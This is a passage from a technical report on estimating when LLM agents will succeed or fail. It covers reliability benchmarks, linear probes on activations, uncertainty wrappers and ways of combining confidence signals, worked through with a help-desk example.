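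Most models coped well with faults and with changes to their tools, but the fault test may have been too easy. According to the published pseudocode, the test software retried each failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70% on successive retries. Only 10.5% of the simulated faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would then have reached the agent, affecting about 2% of all calls. An agent that made 20 calls would have had a 35% chance of seeing at least one fault. A company that wants to know how its agent handles a broken database would need to simulate a fault that persists through retries.

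Rewordings caused more trouble. On τ-bench, most leading models lost little accuracy when the request was reworded, but on GAIA several lost a lot. Rabanser and colleagues suggest the difference arises because an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, whereas a slightly different reading of an open question can start a completely different search. The robustness formula may understate the problem because it compares only average accuracy. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, the score is still 1.

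The agents' confidence became better calibrated, particularly in Claude models, but their ability to tell successes from failures did not improve as reliably. On GAIA, it hardly improved, and in some of the newest models it got worse. On τ-bench, it generally improved, yet for most models, accepting only the highest-confidence tasks was no better than accepting tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. These results are uncertain because, with 26 tasks, a good model has few failures to detect.

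Faulty answer keys can also make an agent look worse than it is. When the researchers included the 24 τ-bench tasks with errors, the agents seemed more overconfident, because the key marked some of their correct work as wrong. A company that sees confident failures in its own tests should check the answer key before attributing them to the model.

Safety improved most clearly. The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which a fixed rule could often catch before the payment goes through. The safety results depend on assessments by GPT-4o, which is older than most of the models it assessed, and Rabanser and colleagues list this as a limitation. They also used only one set of supporting software for each benchmark, and results could differ with other software.

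### Does reliability follow from capability?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability removes the need to measure reliability separately only at perfect accuracy, where a model always succeeds and can safely report full confidence. Current agents are far from that point on realistic tasks. Two models with the same imperfect accuracy can behave as differently as Agents A and B, and a model can score well on a benchmark but fail when users phrase their requests differently.

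The reply shows that accuracy and reliability can diverge. It doesn't show that greater capability has brought little practical benefit, though the small gains in the overall score can give that impression. Suppose a new model raises the success rate on a task from 10% to 90%. Its true outcome consistency is 0.64 both before and after, because the formula treats regular failure and regular success alike. But the chance of five successes in a row rises from 0.001% to 59%, an enormous improvement for a company that needs the work done, which the consistency score would not reflect.

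The help desk should therefore record the share of tasks that its agent completes successfully in every run, alongside the average success rate. It should measure both separately for each kind of request and for realistic rewordings, then weight the results by the operational profile.

The acceptable amount of variation depends on how the output is used. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone. For brainstorming, variation between runs can be an advantage. At the help desk, an engineer looking for possible causes of a fault might welcome five different suggestions, but a technician about to restart a press needs the same correct instructions every time.

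## Predicting success from the model's internal activations

Behavioural tests require at least one answer, and often several. A company that runs an open model itself can also examine the model's internal state before the model answers.

An LLM processes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand long. The activations at the last token of the prompt are especially useful because they can reflect the whole request and the model computes its first output token from them. A probe tests whether they can also be used to predict if the answer will be right.

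### How to build a probe

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest methods:

1. Collect questions with known answers, run the model on them and mark each of its answers right or wrong.
2. Record the activations at the last token of each question, before the model starts to answer.
3. Average the activations for the questions the model got right, and separately for those it got wrong.
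4. Score a new question by its position along the line between the two averages.
5. Choose the layer with the highest AUROC on questions set aside for this purpose.
6. Test the probe on held-out questions, including some from other sources.

With *h* as a question's activations, *w* as the "right" average minus the "wrong" average, and *m* as the midpoint between them, the score is:

score(*h*) = (*h* − *m*) · *w* / |*w*|

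Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token, with averages of (4, 1) for right answers and (0, −2) for wrong ones. Then *w* is (4, 3), its length is 5 and the midpoint is (2, −0.5). A question with activations of (3, 1.5) differs from the midpoint by (1, 2), so it scores (1 × 4 + 2 × 3) / 5 = 2. The average for right answers scores 2.5 and the average for wrong ones scores −2.5, so the new question looks much like those the model gets right.

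Many other probes use logistic regression, which learns a weight for each activation from the labelled cases. Both methods are linear, meaning they add up weighted activations. The score in the example is not a probability, so a company would have to use known outcomes to convert it into one.

### Transfer between facts and mathematics

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on trivia questions for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested the probes on questions from other sources. For comparison, they trained assessors on embeddings of the question text and asked the models to state their confidence. The table gives AUROC averaged over the six models.

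| Test questions | Probe | Text assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The text assessor did slightly better on trivia, but the probe transferred much better to most of the other sets. Some individual models were exceptions. On simple arithmetic, for example, the largest model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.835 for its probe.

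No method predicted success on the GSM8K word problems much better than chance. The researchers conclude that correctness in factual recall and in mathematical reasoning may correspond to different directions in the activations. The trivia probe worked on simple sums, so the difficulty seems to lie in problems with several steps rather than in arithmetic itself. The models solved only 11% to 44% of the word problems, which is low for their size and suggests that they answered without writing out their working.

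A probe can predict success on mathematics if its training data includes mathematics. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on mathematical problems and reached an average AUROC of 0.84 for a small Qwen model. Classifiers that used only the words of the problem reached 0.64, and those that used only its length reached 0.61.

The probes worked less well when a model reasoned for longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with three levels of reasoning effort, and took the majority answer from five attempts:

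| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | AUROC of linear probe | AUROC of word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

A small neural network trained on the same activations reached 0.76 at high effort, so the activations may still contain some of the information in a form that a linear probe misses. The figures are averages over three test sets, one with only 30 problems. But a decline is plausible, because when a model reasons at length, more of what determines the outcome happens after the prompt.

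### Probes and "I don't know"

Some of the models in *No Answer Needed* replied "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt called for an answer. These questions had the lowest probe scores, below questions that the models answered incorrectly. The researchers suggest that the probe may therefore measure a kind of confidence. However, they had labelled these replies as wrong answers and trained the probe partly on them. Some of the probe's AUROC may therefore come from predicting "I don't know" replies, which a company can see without a probe.

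For one Mistral model, the correct answers that the probe scored highest included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. So the probe may respond partly to how well known a subject is, which a company could estimate from page views.

### Activations and correct code

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The model passed 40% of the tasks on its first attempt. Di Cicco trained logistic regression probes on the activations at the last prompt token and averaged the results over 50 random train/test splits of the tasks.

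The probe's mean AUROC was 0.881, against 0.657 for a predictor that used only prompt length. Length explains little of the probe's success. When Di Cicco estimated how each of the 2,560 activations varied with prompt length and subtracted that part, the AUROC fell only to 0.842. More flexible predictors based on length did no better than the simple one.

Wording and difficulty could explain more of the probe's performance. The tasks were divided into easy, medium and hard tiers, but Di Cicco did not test how well the tier alone predicted success. On the same benchmark, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that word counts predicted success with an AUROC of up to 0.86, while their best probe reached 0.91. They used other models and counted a task as solved if any of five attempts passed, so their figures are not directly comparable with Di Cicco's. Still, the figures suggest that a word-count baseline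 might have come much closer to Di Cicco's probe than the length baseline did.

Rathnasuriya and Yang fed each finished program back into the model that wrote it and measured the effective rank of the activations, which is roughly the number of independent directions over which they spread. For CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder on the stricter HumanEval, failing programs had a higher effective rank on average than passing ones in many middle and later layers. The models' token probabilities had often failed to separate the same two groups. But the researchers call the analysis exploratory and did not train a predictor on it. They also report no control for program length, which could affect the effective rank.

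### General signals or signals for one task?

A probe that works only on the benchmark it was trained on is of little use to a company with different requests. In the master's thesis *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) tested whether probes transfer between LiveCodeBench and the library-based BigCodeBench. The probes used activations from the model's response, mostly at or near its end, so they could not predict success before the model attempted the task. The table gives the average AUROC for four open models.

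| Probe trained on | Tested on LiveCodeBench | Tested on BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| BigCodeBench | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Each probe's AUROC fell on the other benchmark but stayed above chance, so the signal seems to be partly general. For each test, Klassert reported the result at the token position that scored best on that test, so all four figures are somewhat optimistic.

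Probes transferred much better within BigCodeBench. When Klassert left out one subject area at a time, such as cryptography or tasks involving dates and times, the average loss was at most 0.022 for every model. Probes may therefore transfer better to a new subject than to a new type of task.

Most of the signal was available early. On LiveCodeBench, probes at the first token of the response reached 0.78 to 0.86, compared with 0.85 to 0.90 at the last token of the code. Combining several positions or using the whole sequence of activations did not consistently improve the results.

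### Probing a model while it reasons

A probe can also use activations from the first part of a model's reasoning. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that a linear probe could predict after only a few reasoning tokens whether the final answer would be correct. The probe predicted this better than the length of the text so far or the model's uncertainty about the next token did. The paper warns that the text may already contain parts of the answer by then.

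In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. An early test on logic puzzles used all the text before the line marked as the final answer. In 56% of the answers, the model had already stated the correct conclusion in that text, so the probe might have been checking a visible answer instead of predicting one.

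Kirin therefore ran a new test that used only the first 48 tokens and left out responses where a program detected a stated answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, against 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens written so far. Only 45 of the 412 test answers were wrong, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Kirin used a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles to test whether the probe was mainly detecting difficulty. The comparison was a predictor that used the token probabilities and six facts about each puzzle, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof. This predictor scored 0.681 and the probe scored 0.683. Together they scored 0.734, but the confidence interval for the gain narrowly included zero.

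Difficulty cannot explain all of the probe's success, however. Kirin also compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle, and the probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs. But a simple classifier that used the words of the same 48 tokens did so in 75%. Both scores seem to reflect how early an answer reaches its conclusion. The wrong answer did so sooner in most pairs, and in a larger set of pairs, the probe did little better than chance when the wrong answer was not the quicker one. On GSM8K and on a related model, the probe's results for such pairs were too uncertain to distinguish from chance. A company gains nothing from access to the activations where a classifier of the visible text does equally well.

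### Self-knowledge, difficulty or a quirk of the data?

A probe could predict success for three very different reasons. The activations might contain information about what this particular model can do, they might show how difficult the question is for any model, or they might reflect a quirk of the dataset, such as a phrase that happens to occur in its harder questions. Three controls would help to tell these apart:

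| Control | If the probe detects the model's own limits | If it detects difficulty | If it detects a quirk of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on questions from another source | Still works | Works if difficulty shows in the same way | Fails |
| Use another model's activations to predict the same results | Works less well | Works about as well | Works about as well |
| Compare right and wrong answers to one question | Above 50% | About 50% | About 50% |

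The last control is possible only after the model has started to write. Before that, all its answers to a question share the same activations, so a probe can estimate only the model's expected accuracy on that question.

Dataset quirks probably explain some of these results. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of their datasets, most of the directions from the smaller datasets were almost unrelated. They concluded that some probes had learned cues specific to one dataset. Such cues don't as easily explain the trivia probe's success on other factual questions.

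Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used the second control in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained probes to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model given the same question. The main tests covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on three sets of factual questions and two sets of math questions. Across all the questions, using the model's own activations gave no general advantage.

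This could happen even if each model had some information about its own limits, because the models were either all right or all wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. Information about one model's success would therefore usually apply to the other. Ashuach and colleagues then looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations now did better in all nine factual comparisons but had no advantage in mathematics. When they added a 32-billion-parameter model, the advantage on two of the factual sets was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC.

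The difference makes sense because two models may have learned different facts, so success on a factual question depends partly on which model is answering. The difficulty of a mathematical problem may depend more on the problem itself.

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, found further evidence for shared difficulty. They asked six open models to name the word that matched a definition, in English and in Chinese. Probes predicted a model's failures better than chance, but the other five models' average failure rate on the same word predicted them better than any probe did. Xia and colleagues therefore treat a probe as a useful warning, not as evidence that a model can assess itself.

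Difficulty for models differs from difficulty for people. Lugoloobi and colleagues used mathematics problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Their probes predicted both these ratings and the model's success rate from the model's activations. The probe trained on the model's results predicted the model's failures better than the student-based ratings did.

The evidence suggests that probes mostly detect difficulty that similar models share, plus a small amount specific to the model on factual questions. This distinction matters less for deciding which requests to accept than it does in theory, because a reliable estimate of difficulty is useful whatever its source. It matters more for cost, since other models' results or a simple text classifier might provide the same estimate.

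### What a company needs to use a probe

The most obvious obstacle is that users can't access a closed model's activations. The results of Ashuach and colleagues suggest a workaround, which is to run the same requests through an open model and train a probe on its activations to predict whether the closed model will succeed. They tested this only by predicting one open model's success from another's activations, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, so it may work less well for a much stronger closed model.

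A company also needs labelled cases, including enough failures. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that training on about 160 questions gave robust results, and that about 2,560 worked as well as the full training set of more than 48,000. But they had chosen datasets on which the models were often right and often wrong. A model that succeeds on 95% of a company's requests would produce only about 8 failures in 160 cases, and collecting 100 failures would take about 2,000 cases. Kirin had this problem on GSM8K, where the model was right so often that the first test had only 21 wrong answers.

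Once the labels exist, training a probe takes little computation. Training one for *No Answer Needed* took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor, while running the models to collect answers and activations took about 160 hours on graphics processors. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to choose among five set-ups of three models on a mathematics benchmark, and matched the 92% accuracy of the most expensive set-up at about 70% lower cost. Their method required a separate probe for each set-up.

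A company should expect to retrain the probe, or at least retest it, whenever it changes the model. Activations have no fixed meaning across unrelated models, and even an update to the same model can change them. Rathnasuriya and Yang recommend retesting uncertainty scores after every update, and the same makes sense for probes. A company should also record activations in the same way when training the probe and when using it, because the software can affect the results. Klassert generated answers with one piece of software, ran them through another to collect activations, and found small but measurable differences in the token probabilities.

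Comparing a probe with simple baselines can show whether it is worth the work. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compared its probes with a classifier based on word frequencies and text length. The help desk also needs a baseline that predicts success from the kind of question alone. With the failure rates and original mix given earlier, a probe that only recognised the kind of question would have an AUROC of 0.79, even though it could not tell a good diagnosis from a bad one. The help desk should therefore measure the probe's AUROC separately within each kind of question. It should also leave out one kind at a time during training to see how well the probe works on kinds it was not trained on.

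## Combining other indicators with uncertainty

An indicator can predict success well on its own and still add nothing to an uncertainty score. Adding it helps only if it separates right answers from wrong ones among answers with the same uncertainty score.

Suppose the help desk has marked 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. If it accepts only answers with low uncertainty, it accepts 720 right answers and 40 wrong ones, an error rate of 5.3% at 76% coverage. If it also rejects answers to requests flagged as having high demands, it removes 72 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. The remaining 668 answers have an error rate of 3.0% at 66.8% coverage.

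The flag works because it catches half of the wrong answers that got past the uncertainty score but only a tenth of the right ones. In terms of odds (wrong answers per right answer):

odds after = odds before × (share of wrong answers kept ÷ share of right answers kept)

In this example, the flag removes half of the 40 errors but only a tenth of the 720 answers, so the error rate falls from 40/720 (5.6%) to 20/648 (3.1%). A flag that removed the same share of errors as of answers would lower coverage without changing the error rate.

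A flag can also repeat the uncertainty score, as it would if it marked exactly the 240 answers the score rejects. The table compares such a flag with the demand flag, assuming the demand flag catches the same shares of wrong and right answers among those 240 as among the other 760.

| Flag added to the uncertainty score | Wrong answers flagged, of 100 | Right answers flagged, of 900 | AUROC of the flag alone | Error rate after adding it | Coverage |
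|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 5.3% | 76.0% |
| High demands | 50 | 90 | 0.70 | 3.0% | 66.8% |
| Repeat of the uncertainty score | 60 | 180 | 0.70 | 5.3% | 76.0% |

The two flags have the same AUROC, but only the demand flag lowers the error rate. So a company can't choose a second signal by AUROC alone.

The drop from 5.3% to 3.0% also overstates the benefit of the demand flag, because the help desk could have lowered the error rate just by requiring lower uncertainty. If a stricter uncertainty threshold with the same 66.8% coverage let through 28 wrong answers, its error rate would be 4.2%, and the flag would account for only 1.2 points of the 2.3-point drop.

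### Rules in sequence and trained assessors

The simplest way to combine signals is to apply one rule after another and accept only the answers that pass them all. The order doesn't change which answers pass, but it changes the cost. A demand flag needs only the request, so the help desk can apply it before the model runs. In the example, the flag would stop 140 of the 1,000 requests, which would save the help desk the price of sampling answers to them.

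Rules in sequence treat every rejected answer alike, although some rejected answers are much more likely to be right than others. The two signals in the example divide the answers into four groups:

| | No demand flag | Demand flag |
|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty | 20 wrong of 668 (3%) | 20 wrong of 92 (22%) |
| High uncertainty | 30 wrong of 192 (16%) | 30 wrong of 48 (63%) |

A trained assessor that takes both signals as inputs would estimate these error rates instead of returning only "accept" or "reject". The help desk could then give the 192 answers with a 16% error rate a quick check and send the 48 answers with the highest error rate straight to an engineer. With the redundant flag, two of the four groups would be empty, so the flag would add no information to the uncertainty score.

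An assessor needs more labelled cases than a few simple rules do. Five yes-or-no signals make 32 possible groups, and many would contain only a handful of the 1,000 answers. Logistic regression gives each signal one weight and adds up the results, so it doesn't have to estimate each group separately. A random forest can also learn that a signal matters only under certain conditions, but it may need more cases to do so reliably.

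### How an uncertainty wrapper works

An uncertainty wrapper is separate software that attaches an estimated chance of error to each output of an existing model. Kläs and Sembach introduced it in 2019, with traffic sign recognition as their example. The wrapper accounts for three sources of error: the limits of the model itself, poor input, and use outside the conditions the model was intended for.

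Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe its parts. For input quality, the company builds and uses the wrapper as follows:

1. Choose quality factors that could affect the result, such as rain or a dirty lens for a camera. The help desk might use the demand level, agreement among samples, and whether the technician gave a machine number.
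2. Fit a decision tree that divides past cases into groups with similar error rates.
3. Count the errors in each group again, using representative cases that played no part in building the tree.
4. Replace each observed error rate with an upper limit at a chosen level of confidence.
5. For a new request, find its group and read off the limit.

The upper limit protects against trusting groups that look safe only because they contain few cases. The table shows this limit for three groups with the same observed error rate, calculated at 99% confidence using the standard exact method for proportions.

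| Cases in the group | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 12.6% |
| 200 | 4 | 2% | 5.7% |
| 2,000 | 40 | 2% | 2.9% |

A separate part of the wrapper estimates the chance that the request is outside the intended scope. According to *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023), this estimate can come from fixed limits on, for example, a car's location, or from the similarity between the current input and the development data. The help desk's scope would be its stated conditions of use, such as questions in English about one range of machines.

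The wrapper then combines the two estimates. Let *q* be the chance of error for a request inside the scope and *s* the chance that the request is outside it. If the company assumes the worst, that every answer outside the scope is wrong, the laws of probability give:

P(error) ≤ 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)

When *q* is 2.9% and *s* is 5%, the limit is 7.8%. Most of that comes from doubt about the scope, so the help desk would gain more from checking the machine number than from sampling further answers.

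*Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, a poster by Kläs and Jöckel, illustrates the result with upper limits on a traffic sign reader's chance of error, at 99.99% confidence. The limit is 0.2% in dry weather in Mannheim and 1.7% in rain. For a car in New York, which is outside the intended scope, the limit is 100%, so the wrapper gives no assurance. To support a limit of 0.2% at that confidence, a group would need about 4,600 independent cases, even with no errors.

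### What the wrapper adds and where it falls short

The main advantage of a wrapper over a random forest is that an engineer can read the decision tree and object to it. If the tree puts questions without a machine number in a low-risk group, someone who knows the work can see the mistake. The wrapper also keeps scope separate from quality, so a request that looks easy but concerns another manufacturer's machine does not get a low error estimate.

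The tree also creates sudden jumps, since a pedestrian 14.9 metres from a camera and one at 15.1 metres may fall into groups with very different error rates. Gerber and colleagues tested five smoother replacements for the tree on simulated street scenes. Random forests looked most promising on the Brier score, but they were slower and harder to interpret. Every replacement, including random forests, made some component of the score worse.

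Groß and colleagues extended the wrapper to several pictures of the same sign, which resembles taking several samples from an LLM. They used the share of readings that matched the combined result as one quality factor. Multiplying the readings' chances of error instead is valid only if the errors are independent. For five readings that each have a 20% chance of error, multiplying gives a 0.03% chance that all are wrong, but if a dirty lens causes every error, the true figure is close to 20%. The same problem arises when an LLM repeats an error across samples. A tree fitted to known outcomes can be used to estimate how often agreeing answers are wrong.

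Extra quality factors don't always help. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) built wrappers for four models that identify blood cells. The basic version used the measurements experts use to classify the cells. Adding the density of similar cells around each cell improved the estimates for one cell type, lowering the Brier score from 0.00286 to 0.00279. None of the additional factors helped for B cells and T cells, which the models already identified very accurately.

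In the same study, the researchers calibrated the wrappers on 2.3 million cells from only 33 blood samples. Cells from one donor are likely to share errors, so the upper limits may be tighter than the data justify. A help desk with thousands of questions about the same few faults would have the same problem.

Scope is harder to estimate than input quality. Jöckel and colleagues did not build a scope model because all of their samples came from the intended use. In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring how far a batch of live data differs from the training data and converting that distance into an expected error rate. They fitted the conversion on batches with a known, increasing share of bad cases.

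The method compares two distributions, so it needs a batch of cases rather than just one. In a simulated driving example, the researchers calculated that it needed 140 cases. At a help desk, a similar method might show that this week's questions differed from earlier ones, but not that a particular question was out of scope.

The three designs suit different amounts of data and different needs for explanation:

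| Design | What it gives the company | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in sequence | Accept or reject | A threshold for each signal | Treats narrow and clear failures alike |
| Trained assessor | An estimated chance of success | Labelled cases from the job | Can be hard to explain and may not transfer |
| Uncertainty wrapper | An upper limit on the chance of error | Labelled cases in every group, and a definition of scope | Sudden jumps between groups; scope is hard to measure for text |

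### The closest equivalents for language models

Most published tests of uncertainty wrappers use images or sensor data. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes one industrial project, in which the institute applied a wrapper to an existing component from IAV, an automotive engineering company. How well a complete wrapper works around an LLM is still largely unknown.

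The need for a separate measure of input quality is clearest with retrieved text, because an LLM can faithfully repeat a passage that doesn't answer the question. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) concluded in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* that existing uncertainty scores cannot reliably estimate correctness in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system adds retrieved text to the prompt.

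*Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) gives one reason to combine other indicators with uncertainty. A model's answers vary less when it has retrieved passages, and it can be more confident in a wrong answer if a passage supports it. The paper therefore predicts how useful each passage will be for answering and estimates the chance of error from those predictions. On six datasets, this worked as well as or better than sampling several answers, and it took less computation.

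That result shows that passage quality can replace sampling, but not how much it would add to sampling. The help desk would have to measure that, for instance by checking whether a low usefulness score still predicts errors when all five sampled answers agree. Geissler, Carella and colleagues at Fraunhofer and Volkswagen are working on a similar measure in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026), also because a similarity search can return text that misleads the model.

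### Adding past results to uncertainty scores

In August 2026, Mbacke and colleagues tested a trained assessor on ordinary questions without retrieved text. Its inputs include uncertainty scores and the model's record on the 20 most similar past requests. Adding only this record to the model's stated confidence helped little, but they also tested a fuller version with scores such as semantic entropy, computed from 20 extra samples per request. The table shows their AUROC results, averaged over three GPT-4.1 models and four sets of questions.

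| Signals used | Extra samples per request | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0 | 0.720 |
| Stated confidence and neighbours | 0 | 0.734 |
| Best sampling score | 20 | 0.711 |
| All of these | 20 | 0.792 |

The full assessor beat the better of stated confidence and the best sampling score in 11 of the 12 cases and was 0.004 behind in the other. Its average lead over all 12 was 0.032, which is a useful gain, particularly as the assessor itself takes almost no computation.

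Most of the improvement over stated confidence came from the sampling scores rather than the neighbours. Stated confidence and sampling seem to catch different errors. On a set of science questions, stated confidence was much better than sampling for the full-size GPT-4.1, with an AUROC of 0.895 against 0.653. Sampling was better on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with 0.769 against 0.632 for stated confidence.

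The study did not test an assessor that used stated confidence and sampling scores without the neighbouring past requests, which is the comparison that would matter most here. Without it, we can't tell how much those requests contributed to the full result. The researchers also tried adding an embedding of the request itself and found no consistent improvement. They suggest that an embedding contains so many numbers that using it requires a more complex assessor and more training data.

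Combining signals also improved calibration, but often no more than temperature scaling, a much simpler correction that adjusts stated confidence with a single number learned from labelled cases. The full assessor had a lower ECE in six of the twelve cases, temperature scaling had a lower ECE in five, and they tied in one. The assessor's largest advantage was on SimpleQA for GPT-4.1, where its ECE was 0.040, compared with 0.183 for temperature scaling.

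A company can therefore benefit from combining different uncertainty scores before it adds any other indicator. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion after testing four methods on four sets of questions with one open model. The most reliable method was CoCoA, which combines the model's confidence in its main answer with how much that answer differs from other sampled answers.

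### Adding information about ambiguity

A high uncertainty score can mean that the model doesn't know the answer or that the question has several answers. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tried to separate these two causes. One of their example questions is what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word. Both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are acceptable, so different answers to this question are weak evidence of an error.

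The researchers trained a classifier to estimate the probability *a* that a question is ambiguous, then used it in two ways. The "gated" version has one error predictor for clear questions and another for ambiguous ones, and mixes their outputs:

error score = (1 − *a*) × score for clear questions + *a* × score for ambiguous questions

The "selective" version keeps a single error predictor and adjusts its score in proportion to *a*. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested both versions on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if the system rejects answers at random and 1 if it rejects all the wrong answers first. The table gives the ratios for Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, where more than half of the questions are ambiguous, and TriviaQA, where about 16% are.

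| Dataset | Uncertainty scores used | Without ambiguity | Gated | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.508 |
| AmbigQA | CoCoA | 0.538 | 0.553 | 0.524 |
| AmbigQA | Six scores together | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.562 |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.761 |
| TriviaQA | CoCoA | 0.753 | 0.773 | 0.784 |
| TriviaQA | Six scores together | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.813 |

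The gains over semantic entropy alone are large, but the gains over all six scores combined range from 0.007 to 0.026. So a new signal looks much more valuable when it is added to one weak score than when it is added to the best available combination. The gains may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose their settings on the same questions they used for these results.

Ambiguity itself may not have produced the gains. The researchers also ran each test with the true ambiguity labels instead of the classifier's estimates, and on TriviaQA the true labels often helped less. The clearest case is an uncertainty score based on repeated prompting, which had a ratio of 0.204 on its own, 0.568 with estimated ambiguity and 0.196 with the true labels. If knowing which questions were ambiguous had caused the improvement, the true labels should have helped too.

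Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability contains more useful information than a yes-or-no label. The gain could also come from the classifier picking up signs of error that have little to do with ambiguity. One passage in the paper lists only uncertainty scores as the classifier's inputs, while others include the model's internal activations. If the classifier did use activations, some of the gain may come from probing them.

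A help desk would also have to decide how to handle ambiguous questions. The study counted an answer as right if it matched any reasonable reading of the question. But a technician who asks which seal fits "the pump" in a factory with two pumps needs the seal for a particular one, so it is better to ask which pump the technician means.

### Six signals that did no better than one

Althoubi found much less benefit from combining signals. Althoubi trained a separate linear assessor for each of eight model set-ups, using 500 mathematics problems, and compared it with agreement among samples. The assessor used six signals: agreement, a probe, the entropy of the answer's tokens, the answer's token probability, output length, and the number of hedging words such as "perhaps".

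The assessor's average AUROC was 0.012 higher than that of agreement alone across all five benchmarks, including the mathematics problems used for training. On the other four benchmarks, the average change was −0.0003. Results for individual set-ups ranged from a gain of 0.030 to a loss of 0.039, and five of the eight did worse with six signals than with agreement alone.

Adding word-sequence counts to token probability on trivia questions also gave small or uncertain gains, as did adding Kirin's probe to simpler predictors on logic puzzles. How much demand ratings would add to an uncertainty score is unknown, because the assessor that Zhou and Pacchiardi's team tested did not use one.

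### Why the results differ

The most likely reason is the source of the labelled data. Mbacke and colleagues trained and tested each assessor on questions from the same dataset, while Althoubi trained on mathematics and tested on other subjects and answer formats. What an assessor learns from one task can be wrong for another. For example, output length predicted success well on open-ended mathematics but much less well on multiple-choice questions, where the answers to easy and hard questions differ less in length.

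Changing a model's settings can even reverse the meaning of a signal. In Althoubi's assessor, a higher token probability for an answer from Qwen3-8B counted in the answer's favour when reasoning was switched off and against it when reasoning was switched on, although the model's weights were the same. A help desk that changes this setting would need to retrain its assessor.

Calibration transferred worse than ranking did. An assessor trained on Gemma models still ranked Olmo models' answers well, with an AUROC of 0.837. But its ECE on those answers was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for an assessor trained on Olmo models. A company that kept its old acceptance threshold for a new model could therefore accept far more errors than it expected.

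Redundancy also explains part of the difference. Agreement had the largest weight in all eight of Althoubi's assessors, and the probe usually had the second largest. Token entropy and hedging words had weights close to zero for almost every model. On the mathematics problems, hedging words alone had an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B, but this fell to 0.474 after a correction for length. The model used more hedging words in longer answers, so they added nothing once the assessor included length.

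Agreement was also a stronger baseline in Althoubi's tests, with an AUROC between 0.845 and 0.898 on all five benchmarks. The sampling scores in Mbacke and colleagues' study averaged 0.711, which left more errors for other signals to detect.

Finally, AUROC can improve without changing any decision. In the example of 1,000 answers, suppose a new signal perfectly separated right from wrong among the 240 answers that the uncertainty score rejects, but did not help with the other 760. AUROC would rise from 0.70 to 0.76, but the help desk would still accept the same 40 wrong answers. Althoubi cites a real case from Ding's study, where a system that used confidence to choose among three models scored 0.36, while always using the middle model scored 0.40.

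The AUROC result is the relevant evidence on whether to accept the winning answer or pass it to a person, a decision that Althoubi's test of weighted voting does not cover. The result is stronger evidence against reusing an assessor on a new job than against training one on the company's own cases.

### A test that removes one signal at a time

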